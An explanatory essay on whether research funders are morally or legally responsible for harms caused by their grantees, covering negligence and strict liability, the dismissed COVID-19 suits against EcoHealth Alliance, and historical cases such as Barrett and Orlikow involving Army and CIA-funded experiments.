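# The moral and legal responsibility of research funders for harms caused by their grantees

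## What does it mean to hold a funder responsible for a grantee's harm?

Research funders are the foundations, government agencies, charities and individuals that pay for research, and their grantees are the people and organisations that carry it out. Research sometimes injures people who had no part in it, for instance when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. The injured will usually first try to hold responsible the researchers and the university or institute that employs them. It is less clear whether they can also hold the funder responsible. American plaintiffs have tried to do so over the COVID-19 pandemic by suing EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed US government money on to a laboratory in Wuhan.

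### From the donor to the injured outsider

Money for research often changes hands several times. For example, a donor endows a foundation, which makes a grant to an intermediary, an organisation that passes on part of what it receives and is therefore both grantee and funder. The intermediary picks a research group, the group spends the money on an experiment, and the experiment injures an outsider who has no contract with any of them and has probably never heard of the foundation. Many funding chains are shorter, but in the long ones, the people who decide where the money goes may know very little about what happens in the lab.

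Under a US tax regulation, the Treasury Department's *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations* (1972), money that an intermediary passes on does not count as the foundation's own grant to the final recipient if the foundation has not earmarked it for a named recipient and has no agreement, written or oral, that lets it cause a recipient to be chosen. This holds even if the foundation has reason to believe that certain organisations will benefit, provided that the intermediary makes the choice itself. Foundations write the rule into their own terms. The Mott Foundation's *Re-granting* guidance, for example, allows grantees to pass money to organisations that they select "completely independently". The rule determines who must do the paperwork for each grant, not who must compensate someone who is injured. But it gives a foundation a reason to stay out of the choice of research group, which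 is a problem for anyone who wants the foundation to scrutinise that group's safety record.

### How much control the funder keeps

Of the ways to fund research, an unrestricted gift leaves the funder with the least control. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) defines a gift as a contribution over which the funder "does not retain control". Under Harvard's *Policy on Distinguishing Gifts vs Sponsored Awards*, a giver may name an area of research but does not prescribe a workplan or approve budget changes. The giver will also find it very hard to get the money back unless somebody deliberately misuses a restricted gift. Harvard describes accountability for the use of a gift as "more moral than legal".

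A project grant gives the funder more control. The research group writes a proposal, and the funder chooses it from among others. According to *Grants/Contracts Differences*, from the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, the applicant for a US federal grant defines the scope of the work and owes best efforts, and a failure to perform may be perfectly reasonable. The funder therefore exercises most of its control when it decides whether to fund the proposal. Research grants are usually renewable, so the funder can usually make that decision again at renewal.

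Under a contract with deliverables, the funder describes the work. If the contract is a US federal one, the agency also inspects what it receives, must approve any change of key personnel, and treats non-performance as default. A funder has the most control when it runs the programme itself, with its own staff directing the researchers and setting the protocols, though it is then hardly just a funder. The US government's cooperative agreement falls just short of this. It resembles a grant, except that the agency expects "substantial involvement", which in research usually means that a federal employee guides, coordinates or takes part in the project. Normal oversight does not count as substantial involvement, according to OSTI.

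The ranking is rougher than it looks because it combines a funder's power over what gets done with its presence while the work is done. The U.S. Code (2021) separates grants from cooperative agreements by the agency's involvement, but it defines a procurement contract mainly by whether the government is buying something for its own use. An agency can order a detailed report and never visit the laboratory that produces it. That agency has specified a great deal but observed almost nothing, and the safety of outsiders depends on observing the work.

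The label on a payment is a poor guide to how much control the funder had, so one has to read the terms. The University of California observes that private foundations almost always call their charitable payments "grants", including those the university would record as gifts.

### Three questions in one word

Someone who calls a funder "responsible" may mean that it is culpable, and so deserves moral blame for its choice, whether or not there are legal consequences. They may mean that it is liable, and so has a legal obligation to pay for the harm or otherwise answer for it. Or they may mean that it should be accountable, under some arrangement that makes it explain, correct or repair what followed from its grant, with or without a court. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability more strictly: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which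 can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court or a tax office, for example.

With a drunk driver all of these arrive together, which is perhaps why people seldom separate them. With funders they come apart.

To start with culpability, suppose a donor hears from a former technician that a laboratory fakes its safety inspections. She believes him but gives the laboratory a million dollars anyway because she admires its director. By luck, nothing escapes. Most people would say she acted badly, but nobody has suffered a loss to sue over, and nobody has standing to make her explain an unrestricted gift.

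A famous case of liability without blame is *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Two mill owners, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. The owners took no part in the works and knew of no weakness in the ground. The builders came upon old mine shafts full of loose soil and failed to take proper care over them. Water from the reservoir later broke through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. The law report, *John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks Plaintiffs in Error; and Thomas Fletcher*, records that both sides accepted the builders as competent and that the owners were free of any "personal negligence or default whatever". The owners still had to pay, because, as Lord Cranworth held, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land is liable for its escape "however careful he may have been".

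Because Fletcher sued, the mill owners also had to account for themselves in court. On the Lords' reasoning, they would have owed him the same money even if he had never discovered whose water it was, and they would then have been liable without being accountable to anyone. The case is no precedent for making funders pay, however, because the mill owners owned the reservoir and used it for their own mill, whereas a foundation pays for an experiment that belongs to somebody else.

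A funder can also be accountable without being to blame or owing damages. When a private foundation (roughly, a charity that lives on an endowment or on a few donors' money) makes certain kinds of grant, US law gives it what the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* calls expenditure responsibility. The foundation "is not an insurer of the activity" of its grantee, according to the Treasury Department, but it must make reasonable efforts to see that the grantee spends the money as intended, obtain reports from the grantee, and report to the tax authority. Suppose that a foundation checks a grantee properly and the grantee's treasurer then diverts the funds. The foundation is not to blame and owes nobody damages, but it must still take reasonable steps to recover the money, suspend further payments and disclose the diversion in its annual return. If it does so, it has met its obligations.

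This form of accountability applies mainly to grants to other private foundations and to bodies outside the ordinary class of charities, which leaves out most grants to universities. It also concerns how the money is spent, so a grantee that spends every dollar on the dangerous experiment it promised to carry out has complied in full.

### What an injured outsider would have to prove

The usual route to liability for an accident is a claim of negligence. LibreTexts' *Negligence*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the standard four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and by the breach caused damage. (Some lawyers count three. The South Carolina Bar's *Elements of Civil Causes of Action* (2021) folds causation and damage into one, with no change of substance.)

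A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or class of people. *Elements of a Negligence Claim* (James, 2020), a one-page handout from Oregon's Office of Legislative Counsel, gives the example of what businesses owe their customers, including protection against dangers the business knows or should know about. An outsider harmed by a grantee is not the foundation's customer, patient or tenant. If a court finds that the foundation owed this person no duty, the negligence claim fails, however careless the foundation was.

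Breach means falling short of reasonable care. For a funder that might be ignoring a reviewer who warned that the laboratory was unsafe.

Causation has two parts, actual cause and proximate cause. In the textbook's example, a driver named David hits Sarah as she crosses the road. Kevin, who has neglected his faulty brakes for years, then hits the ambulance taking her to hospital, and she dies from the second collision. David is an actual cause of her death because she would not have been in the ambulance without his driving. A court must also decide whether he is a proximate cause, meaning one connected closely enough to the harm for the law to attach liability, given that Kevin's negligence came in between. A funder is in a similar position to David, because someone else's conduct always comes between the grant and the injury.

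The last element, damage, requires an actual loss. This is why nobody could sue the donor who backed the lucky laboratory.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff must prove causation and damage but not breach, so it doesn't matter how careful the defendant was. The model jury instruction in the Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities* makes a person who carries out an activity such as blasting liable for the injuries it proximately causes "regardless of the amount of care used". Courts reserve this rule for a small class of activities. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law whose text appears in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, sets two conditions: the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it is not in common usage. One of its illustrations is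 a farmer who takes every reasonable precaution when burning straw off his fields, though about one in ten such fires still escapes. Shavell (2018), an economist of law, accepts that courts apply both conditions but argues that the second is a mistake, and that strict liability would also be desirable for some common dangerous activities.

Under either wording, strict liability falls on whoever "carries on" the activity. This plainly includes a funder that runs its own research programme, but it does not obviously include a foundation that only sends a cheque and reads an annual report, since the foundation's own activity may be limited to grantmaking.

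### An example with numbers

Several of the arguments about funders depend on amounts, and one example can illustrate them all. Its figures are invented and don't describe a real foundation or estimate the danger of real research.

A foundation has $500 million in assets. It gives $2 million to a research group whose budget is $5 million, and other funders supply the remaining $3 million. The group's project carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $10 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability:

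$10 billion × 1/10,000 = $1 million.

The $1 million is an average over many imaginary runs of the project. In 9,999 runs out of 10,000 there is no harm, and in the other the harm is $10 billion, twenty times everything the foundation owns. Against a budget of $5 million, an expected harm of $1 million looks like a cost that good research could easily justify, especially to a funder that practises hits-based giving and pays for many projects likely to fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. It looks much harder to justify to the people who would suffer the $10 billion in harm.

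The expected harm is that of the whole project, and the foundation is not necessarily responsible for 40 per cent of it just because it supplied 40 per cent of the money. Its grant may have changed nothing if the other funders would have made up the missing $2 million, but if the project would have collapsed without the grant, all of the expected harm depended on it.

### Why the funder is a hard case

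Suppose a foundation funds an experiment that causes harm, though harm was unlikely. Somebody at the foundation read the proposal, compared it with others and chose it. The foundation could have refused, and the researchers had no right to its money. This makes the foundation quite unlike a bystander who failed to prevent an accident. But the researchers designed and ran the experiment, had professional obligations of their own, and knew far more about what could go wrong.

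In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, a May 2026 essay on research that can serve harmful as well as beneficial ends, Williams-Jones treats shared responsibility as normal in modern science. Researchers shape which risks are foreseeable, institutions and funders influence which work gets support, and none of them has full control. He insists that spreading responsibility does not diminish it. That seems right as a description, but it doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility. The foundation might deserve a good deal of blame and owe nothing in law, or it might owe a great deal of money for a choice that was reasonable at the time. The injured outsiders still need to know whether the foundation must pay any of the $10 billion.

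## Are funders liable when research they paid for is blamed for a pandemic?

Three groups of plaintiffs and one widow have sued EcoHealth Alliance in New York over COVID-19. Judges dismissed each case before either side had to produce evidence, and two appellate courts have upheld dismissals. The main reason was that the plaintiffs gave the judges no grounds to think EcoHealth controlled the laboratory it paid. Most outsiders injured by a funder's grantee would have the same trouble showing that the funder controlled the grantee.

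### Between the NIH and Wuhan

EcoHealth studied new coronaviruses in bats and tried to work out which of them could infect people. The money came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In 2014 the NIH gave EcoHealth a five-year award for work on bat coronaviruses. Each annual notice of award up to 2019 set aside money for a subcontract with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the NIH had approved that arrangement, as the New York Supreme Court noted in *Matter of McKinniss v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024). (In New York, confusingly, the Supreme Court is a trial court, and the highest court is the Court of Appeals.)

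EcoHealth was both the NIH's grantee and the Wuhan institute's funder. It also did its own research and treated the institute as a partner, so it was more involved in the science than a foundation that only sends money.

The NIH renewed the grant in July 2019. According to the New York Supreme Court's *Vega v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2023), the NIH told EcoHealth in April 2020 not to send any of the renewed grant to the Wuhan institute, and EcoHealth confirmed that it had not yet sent any. Any grant money that contributed to a leak in 2019 must therefore have come from the earlier award.

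### The four suits

*McKinniss* came first, in October 2022. Eight plaintiffs, most of them representing the estates of people who had died, sued EcoHealth, its president Peter Daszak, the virologist Ralph Baric and others. They alleged that Baric and Daszak had enhanced a bat virus, created the COVID-19 virus at the Wuhan institute and negligently released it. Their amended complaint made thirteen claims, including negligence, battery and breach of warranty, and Justice Sherri Eisenpress dismissed them all in September 2023.

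The plaintiffs asked the judge to reconsider and offered more documents, including a congressional report on the pandemic's origins. She refused in February 2024 because most of the documents were older than the original motion and the plaintiffs had no excuse for leaving them out. She added that the documents would not have changed her analysis. She had dismissed the negligence claims because she found that EcoHealth owed the plaintiffs no duty of care, and stronger evidence of a laboratory leak would not create one.

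In *Vega*, a man who had caught COVID-19 several times and the representatives of two people who had died brought four claims. Justice James McCormack dismissed the claims in December 2023.

The plaintiffs in *Golden* were six estates and one survivor. The trial judge dismissed the case in February 2024, and five judges of the New York Appellate Division unanimously upheld the dismissal in *Golden v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused to hear the plaintiffs' appeal in *Jenny Golden, etc. v EcoHealth Alliance Inc* (2026).

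The fourth plaintiff, Susan Heath of Colorado, sued in federal court two years after her husband, Henry Hurst, died of COVID-19 in October 2021. She alleged that the virus had leaked from the Wuhan institute in September 2019 and that EcoHealth had allocated the institute more than $76,000 that year. Judge Jennifer Rochon dismissed the case in December 2024, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal in September 2025 (*Heath v. EcoHealth All*, 2025). The U.S. Supreme Court denied her petition, No. 25-740, without comment on 23 February 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

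### Nobody decided where the virus came from

Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or spread to people from animals, and no judge in these cases resolved the question.

The judges didn't need to decide where the virus came from. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim. EcoHealth therefore won even on the assumption that the virus had leaked from a laboratory it funded. In *Heath*, EcoHealth also argued that the plaintiff's account of the origin was implausible, but Judge Rochon didn't have to rule on that.

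The appellate judges in *Golden* were careful to stay out of the dispute. The trial judge had taken judicial notice that experts had reached no consensus, meaning he accepted this as fact without requiring proof. The New York Appellate Division declined to do even that, because it thought the issue too complex to understand without expert guidance. Seven months earlier, in *Matter of SARS-CoV-2 v Eco Health Alliance Inc* (2025), the Appellate Division had refused the plaintiffs' request to take judicial notice of a House of Representatives subcommittee's final report on the pandemic.

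In *Vega*, Justice McCormack wrote that "it is believed" that the virus escaped from the Wuhan institute, and later that the exact manner of its escape is unknown. Read alone, this passage could mislead, because he was setting out the facts for the purposes of the motion and had heard no evidence on the point. The institute rejects the claim and, together with the city government and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is suing the state of Missouri in a Wuhan court for about $53.5 billion over officials' statements about the virus's origin, as reported in The News International's *Chinese court hears $53.5 billion COVID defamation suit against US State of Missouri*.

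### Why EcoHealth owed no duty of care

In New York, the judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, partly on policy grounds. In *Golden*, the New York Appellate Division found that the plaintiffs had alleged only a general duty to society, not the "specific duty" to themselves that the law requires.

If the plaintiffs were right, the harm in these cases also came from somebody else's laboratory. New York courts rarely require one party to prevent another from hurting people. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described two situations in which they may do so. In the first, the defendant has actual control over the person who does the harm, as an employer has over an employee. In the second, the defendant's relationship with the victim requires it to protect the victim from others, as a railway must protect its passengers. In either situation, the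 relationship must put the defendant in the best position to prevent the harm.

The rule comes from *Hamilton v. Beretta*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 2001. Relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers. They argued that the manufacturers could control how their guns were marketed and distributed, and so owed a duty to the people criminals later shot. The court disagreed because the potential plaintiffs included thousands of gun violence victims, the connection between a manufacturer and a particular victim was too tenuous, and the burdens of imposing a duty would outweigh its social benefit.

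Judge Rochon thought that EcoHealth was in much the same position as the gun manufacturers. The cases are alike in that a third party's conduct comes between the defendant and the victim. But a gun manufacturer sells to thousands of buyers it never meets, whereas EcoHealth had a contract with one known institute and could, in principle, have asked for safety conditions before paying. This suggests that a funder is better placed than a gun manufacturer to prevent harm. Judge Rochon did not discuss this difference, and she had little reason to, given Heath's complaint.

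Heath's complaint accused EcoHealth of funding laboratories with "no oversight and no way of knowing" how safe they were, and of having "no supervision nor control" over the institute. These claims might have helped her prove a breach of duty, but they also amounted to an admission that EcoHealth lacked the control that would have given it a duty. On appeal she argued instead that EcoHealth had "actively created the risk" by engineering viruses itself. The judges said that her complaint did not support this.

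She also argued that EcoHealth could have foreseen the escape of a dangerous virus. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit doubted this but held that it made no difference. Under New York law, foreseeability determines the scope of an existing duty but cannot create one by itself. Under this rule, a funder that expected an accident and said nothing would owe outsiders no duty unless it also had control or a special relationship with them. Such a funder would deserve a great deal of blame, but the judges in these cases were not assessing blame, so their rulings are not evidence that EcoHealth was careful.

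Heath's best precedent was *Baker v. Saint-Gobain*, in which a federal court held that manufacturers had a duty not to pollute their neighbours' drinking water with the chemical PFOA. Judge Rochon distinguished the case because the manufacturers discharged the chemical from their own plants and controlled how they disposed of it, while EcoHealth had provided some money to an institute that ran its own laboratory.

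### Hundreds of millions of plaintiffs

Besides considering control, the judges feared the consequences of recognising a duty to anyone at all. Justice Eisenpress, in a passage Judge Rochon quotes, pointed out that the *McKinniss* plaintiffs were no different from anybody else in the world who had caught the virus. If EcoHealth owed them a duty, it owed one to over 770 million people, whose claims would total $77 billion at only $100 each. EcoHealth would in effect have insured the whole world against COVID-19.

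Justice McCormack similarly thought that there could be hundreds of millions of plaintiffs in the United States once family members' claims were included. More than 100 million people there had caught the disease, and over 1.1 million had died.

The *Vega* plaintiffs replied that the time limit for suing was about to expire and no flood of cases had arrived. Justice McCormack answered that the limit might run separately for each infection, so every new strain could expose EcoHealth to new claims. The plaintiffs also argued that most people recover without serious consequences, so only the badly hurt would sue. McCormack doubted that a court could tell someone who had spent ten days in quarantine, away from family and work, that nothing serious had happened to them.

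He was right that the plaintiffs had offered no workable limit on liability. But the argument has the awkward consequence that a defendant becomes safer from liability as the number of its possible victims grows. If a leak had made forty of the laboratory's neighbours ill and the disease had spread no further, nobody could have said that the claims would be limitless.

The same thing happened to the public nuisance claims. A public nuisance is an interference with a right shared by the general public, and a private person can sue over one only for an injury different in kind from everyone else's. The New York Appellate Division accepted in *Golden* that a physical injury normally qualifies. But with a new virus, everyone affected suffers the same kind of injury, though some more severely than others, so nobody qualifies.

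The judges also worried that liability would discourage useful science. Justice Eisenpress wrote of "the chilling of scientific research" that could prevent or cure future pandemics. In the New York Supreme Court, Justice McCormack said that under the *Vega* plaintiffs' theory, every scientist in the world would owe them a duty, and asked whether the people who developed the COVID-19 vaccine should have stopped because of the risks. Judge Rochon adopted the point about chilling in a single sentence. She cited no evidence about how funders behave when they face liability, though none was available on a motion to dismiss. The prediction that liability would discourage research is reasonable but untested in these cases.

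### A warning from inside EcoHealth

Only the judge in *Vega* considered whether EcoHealth would have breached a duty if it had owed one. The plaintiffs relied on a declaration by Andrew Huff, a former EcoHealth employee. Huff said he had warned Daszak about biosafety risks in some of the foreign laboratories EcoHealth worked with, and that neither Daszak nor the executive team took him seriously.

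Justice McCormack gave Huff's declaration little weight because Huff had signed it for other litigation, it was not notarised, and the judge regarded its claim that the laboratories were careless as opinion. Yet earlier in the same decision, the judge had written that a court must accept a plaintiff's submissions as true at this stage and draw every favourable inference from them, which is hard to reconcile with how he treated the declaration. The passage did not affect the result, because he had already found no duty, but it would be a poor guide for a court that found a duty and had to decide how a funder should respond to an insider's warning.

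### Is paying for an experiment abnormally dangerous?

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities looked like a way around the problem of duty. New York's test for such activities is older than the two conditions in the *Restatement (Third)*. It has six factors, none decisive on its own, which the state's highest court took from the *Restatement (Second)* in *Doundoulakis v. Town of Hempstead* (1977). The table gives the main answers of Justice Eisenpress in *McKinniss*, Justice McCormack in *Vega* and Judge Rochon in *Heath*.

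| Factor | The judges' answers |
|---|---|
| A high degree of risk of some harm | Eisenpress: laboratory accidents are rare. Rochon: Heath alleged no facts to show that funding this research created a high risk. |
| A likelihood that the harm will be great | Eisenpress: there is no high degree of risk that scientific research will do great harm. Rochon: Heath did not explain why funding would make a leak likely. |
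| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | McCormack and Rochon: the plaintiffs had not shown this. |
| The activity is not in common usage | Rochon: Heath alleged nothing to show that funding medical research is uncommon. |
| The place is inappropriate | Eisenpress: a laboratory is an appropriate place for research. McCormack: nobody had proved that the Wuhan institute was not. |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | McCormack: preparing vaccines for the next pandemic is worth the risks. Rochon: Heath had not shown that it does, especially as the money came from an NIH grant. |

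The plaintiffs wanted the court to apply these factors to gain-of-function research, experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. A court might well find such experiments abnormally dangerous. But in *Golden*, the New York Appellate Division said it had to decide whether each defendant's conduct was abnormally dangerous, not whether the virus was. The plaintiffs had alleged no connection between EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute except funding, so the conduct in question was "mere funding".

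This fits the rule that strict liability applies to whoever carries on the activity. If it also applied to everyone who paid for a dangerous activity, a bank that lent to a demolition company would be strictly liable for the company's explosions. The courts had good reason not to extend liability that far in a case where the plaintiffs alleged only payment.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit was less consistent about the remaining factors. If the activity is funding, the court should have asked whether a careful funder could have eliminated the risk, for instance by inspecting the laboratory or choosing a safer one. Instead, it asked whether care could have reduced the risk of the research. It also weighed the value of biomedical research in general, not the value of funding this laboratory. EcoHealth therefore benefited both when the court distinguished funding from research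 in considering danger and when it ignored that distinction in considering usefulness.

The treatment of reasonable care has another weakness. Strict liability is meant for activities that remain seriously risky even when everybody is careful. Judge Rochon and the appeals judges said that Heath, by accusing EcoHealth of negligence, had implicitly accepted that care would have reduced the risk. Justice McCormack reasoned that if carelessness caused the leak, care would have prevented it. Both points may be true of this leak, but one careless accident doesn't show that careful laboratories never have accidents. The plaintiffs' case lacked any factual allegation about how often careful laboratories have them.

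### How far the rulings reach

The federal ruling is a summary order from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, marked on its first page as having no precedential effect. Lawyers may cite it, and later judges may find it persuasive but need not follow it. *Golden* carries no such disclaimer and comes from a state appellate court applying its own state's law, so it is probably more important for the next funder sued in New York.

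The refusals by the two highest courts add little weight to the decision in *Golden*. The US Supreme Court does not endorse a decision by declining to review it, and it seldom has reason to take up a question of state negligence law. The New York Court of Appeals gave no view on the merits either. Meanwhile, the losing sides in the two 2023 cases had appealed to another department of the Appellate Division. *Vega* was still pending there in February 2025, when the court gave EcoHealth more time to file its brief (*Vega v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, 2025). *McKinniss* was still pending in March, when the court refused to let a campaigning group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, file a brief of its own (*McKinniss v Ecohealth Alliance, Inc*, 2025).

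All of this is New York law. Judge Rochon applied it to a Colorado widow's case because both sides' briefs assumed it governed, and she did not consider whether Colorado's law was different. Courts in another state could require one party to control another in more situations.

The judges in *Heath* did not decide causation either. EcoHealth had argued that Heath could not establish it, but Judge Rochon found that there was no duty and went no further. *No Liability for Contributing Funding for Research Activities* (2025), a notice from the law firm Holland & Knight, presents her decision as resting on proximate cause and as protecting research sponsors. The decision does protect sponsors who keep their distance from the research, but on the ground that they have no duty. A sponsor that did have a duty might still have to argue about proximate cause, and *Heath* would not help it there.

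The rulings are still reassuring for an ordinary foundation. If the foundation with $500 million in assets chose a risky project, gave it $2 million and read the annual reports, a New York judge who followed *Golden* would almost certainly dismiss a suit by the people who suffered the $10 billion of harm. A donor further up the funding chain than EcoHealth would have an even stronger defense, because it is further from the laboratory. The foundation's lawyers might also advise it to control the project as little as possible.

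### What a stronger complaint would have to allege

A plaintiff with a better case would start with specific facts about the funder's control. For example, the subgrant might have let the funder approve each experiment, inspect the laboratory or order the work to stop. Judge Rochon looked for an "authority or ability", under a contract or otherwise, to "dictate or suggest" what the institute did with the money or in its laboratories. Many funders can make suggestions, but the appeals judges asked for "actual control", so a plaintiff would be wise to show that the funder had used its powers before the accident and that those powers covered safety.

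The power to withhold money probably does not amount to control. In 2020 the NIH could tell EcoHealth not to pay the Wuhan institute, but that power would not have let it decide how the institute's staff handled viruses, and a laboratory with other income can carry on. A US federal cooperative agreement, which lets the agency's own employees guide the project, comes much closer to control than an ordinary grant does.

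The plaintiff could instead allege that the funder took part in the dangerous work. The funder would then answer for its own conduct, like the manufacturers in *Baker*. The plaintiffs in *McKinniss* and *Golden* tried this. The *Golden* plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had "deliberately engaged" in creating and modifying dangerous coronaviruses, but the New York Appellate Division found nothing in the complaint that connected the defendants to the Wuhan institute except funding. A later plaintiff would have to say which of the funder's staff did what, in which experiment and when. This is difficult because the funder and the laboratory have that information, and the case is dismissed before a court can order the funder to hand over its files.

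Both federal courts also held it against Heath that she never alleged EcoHealth's payments went to gain-of-function research. The *Golden* plaintiffs did allege this and still lost. So the allegation may be necessary, but it is not enough without control or participation.

For strict liability, the plaintiff would also need to allege facts in the complaint about the danger that remains even when everyone is careful, such as a record of escapes from well-run laboratories, and explain why the funder was itself carrying on the activity. Under either theory, the plaintiff would eventually have to prove that the pathogen came from that laboratory and from work the grant supported. Nobody has yet been able to prove this for COVID-19.

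Even a plaintiff who could prove all of this would still have to persuade a court that the duty extends to all 770 million. Under *Hamilton*, control creates a duty partly because the relationship limits how many people the defendant owes it to. An employer's driver endangers a limited number of road users, whereas a virus laboratory can endanger everyone. A court might accept a duty to the laboratory's neighbours, or to a town where an outbreak began and ended, but a duty to everyone harmed by a pandemic would be the hardest to establish.

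## When have funders been made to answer in court?

The plaintiffs who sued EcoHealth Alliance could show little more than that it had paid a laboratory. Plaintiffs in other cases had more evidence. Some argued that the funder controlled the dangerous work or did part of it itself. Others argued that it knowingly gave substantial help to someone else's wrong, which lawyers call aiding and abetting. Both arguments have occasionally succeeded, but no court in the cases below made a funder pay for a laboratory accident that injured outsiders.

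### Suing the US government

Several of the defendants were agencies of the US government, which pays for a great deal of dangerous research. Unlike a foundation, the government must consent before anyone can sue it for damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent, with some exceptions, for negligence by government employees where a private person would be liable for the same conduct.

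For a funder, the most important exception is the one for discretionary functions. It protects decisions in which officials weigh competing policies, even if they decide badly, so that judges don't remake government policy by awarding damages. In *Nevin v. United States* (1983), the plaintiffs blamed a death on a simulated biological attack the Army had carried out on San Francisco. A general had considered national security, secrecy and the medical risks when he chose which bacterium to release. A federal appeals court held that the exception protected his choice.

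The government is also not liable for harms caused by its independent contractors. A research institute can still be an independent contractor if it takes federal money and must follow federal standards. The Supreme Court's test, quoted in *Herman James Carter v. Jack Arthur Harris*, is whether the government supervises the institute's "day-to-day operations".

Strict liability is not available either, because the Supreme Court decided in 1953 that the Act's words "negligent or wrongful act or omission" exclude it (Congressional Research Service, 2007). Someone injured by federal research must therefore prove carelessness, however dangerous the work was. Congress made an exception for the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, when it made the government liable on the same terms as the vaccine's manufacturers, including strict liability.

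A private foundation has none of these defences, so a court might hold it liable for a funding decision for which the government would be immune.

### The Army's mouse tests

In 1951 the Army's Chemical Corps contracted with the New York State Psychiatric Institute, a state hospital, to test chemicals related to mescaline on its patients. The Army wanted to know whether the chemicals would make useful weapons. It made them and was supposed to test them on animals, while the hospital's doctors designed the human experiments and gave the injections.

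Harold Blauer, a 42-year-old tennis professional, entered the hospital in December 1952 with severe depression after a divorce. He was getting better and was a few weeks from going home. He received injections that, without his knowledge, had nothing to do with his treatment, and he often complained about them. When he told his therapist that he wanted to stop, he learned that if he did, he would have to go back to one of the hospitals where he had been miserable. On 8 January 1953 a doctor gave him 450 milligrams of a compound code-named EA 1298, sixteen times his only previous dose of it. He died less than two and a half hours later.

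His daughter Elizabeth Barrett eventually sued on behalf of his estate, and the case went to trial in 1986. In the often-cited *Barrett v. United States* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held the funder liable for the experiment, but on a narrow ground. Judge Motley held that the discretionary function exception gave the Army immunity for its decisions to plan, start and fund the programme, and for its choice of this hospital.

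The estate also could not hold the Army liable for what the hospital's doctors did. Judge Motley found that the Army did not supervise the doctors day to day, because they designed their own procedures and the Army never interfered. She found this even though the Army supplied the chemicals and equipment and had the right to end the contract, audit the work, approve the supervisor, demand quarterly reports and stop the doctors from publishing. She cited an earlier case in which the government was not liable for a contractor's negligence, even though the contract let the Army Corps of Engineers enforce safety specifications.

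That left the animal tests, which the Army's own staff had carried out. Toxicologists at the time measured how poisonous a chemical was by its LD-50, the dose that kills half the animals that receive it. They would find one dose that killed none of the animals and another that killed all of them, then try doses in between. The Army gave twenty mice 1.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and ten mice 12.5 milligrams, and none died. It gave five mice 100 milligrams, and all died. It then stopped testing and told the hospital that the LD-50 was between 20 and 80. It knew that the hospital would do no more animal tests before injecting people. Judge Motley called this grossly negligent.

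The government replied that the carelessness had made no difference. After Blauer's death, the University of Michigan tested EA 1298 properly and found an LD-50 in mice of 57.7, within the Army's range. Judge Motley disagreed with the government. She found that a proper study would have given the hospital an exact figure and useful raw data, and that Paul Hoch, the psychiatrist who set the doses, would then have known that the fatal dose was dangerously high.

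This is the most debatable step in the case. The accepted practice was to divide an animal LD-50 by 100 to get a safe first dose for a person. On the Army's figures, that gives between 0.2 and 0.8 milligrams per kilogram. Blauer's first injection, at 0.4, was within that range, but his last, at 6.47, was about eight times the upper limit. Judge Motley thought the Army's data were so poor that not even an expert could have worked out a safe dose from them, though Hoch had arguably been given enough information to be worried. In any case, Hoch's own mistakes did not relieve the Army of liability, and it had to pay the full $702,044. Researchers' later carelessness does not necessarily free a negligent funder from liability for the injury.

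Most of the award, $500,000, was for Blauer's suffering during the roughly hour and a half before he lost consciousness. The estate got nothing for the pain of the four earlier injections. Judge Motley explained that the government was not liable "simply for deciding to have the experiments performed".

She was applying an immunity that foundations don't have, so the case leaves open whether a private body would have been liable for that decision. But her reason for holding the Army liable applies to anyone. She pointed out that, under New York law, a drug company that gave a hospital inadequate toxicity tests would have been liable if a patient then died of an overdose. A foundation that sent a laboratory a virus strain with careless safety data would be in a similar position, at least towards the people who handled the strain.

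### Can a decision to fund be negligent?

Nobody in *Barrett* could argue that the funding itself was negligent, because the Army was immune. Eight months later, another federal judge allowed almost the same argument.

In the 1950s the CIA ran a secret programme, MKULTRA, to study brainwashing and chemical and biological warfare. It set up a front organisation, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, to pass money to researchers. A CIA employee read an article by Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist at the Allan Memorial Institute in Montreal, about "psychic driving", in which a patient listens to a recorded statement repeatedly. The employee invited Cameron to apply for a grant. In his application, Cameron said he would first break down a patient's habits with intensive electric shocks, sensory isolation and days of drug-induced sleep. He also proposed to use LSD. The CIA approved the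 grant in March 1957 and paid it until June 1960.

Nine of Cameron's former patients sued the US government, claiming that the CIA had been negligent in funding him and in supervising the employees who chose him. Because they sued over the CIA's own negligence rather than Cameron's conduct, they didn't need to show that the CIA controlled his work, and there was no direct evidence that it had set the terms of his experiments. In *Orlikow v. United States* (1988), Judge Penn of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that these were valid claims of negligence. He wrote that a government that picks a third party to carry out its policy has a duty to do so reasonably.

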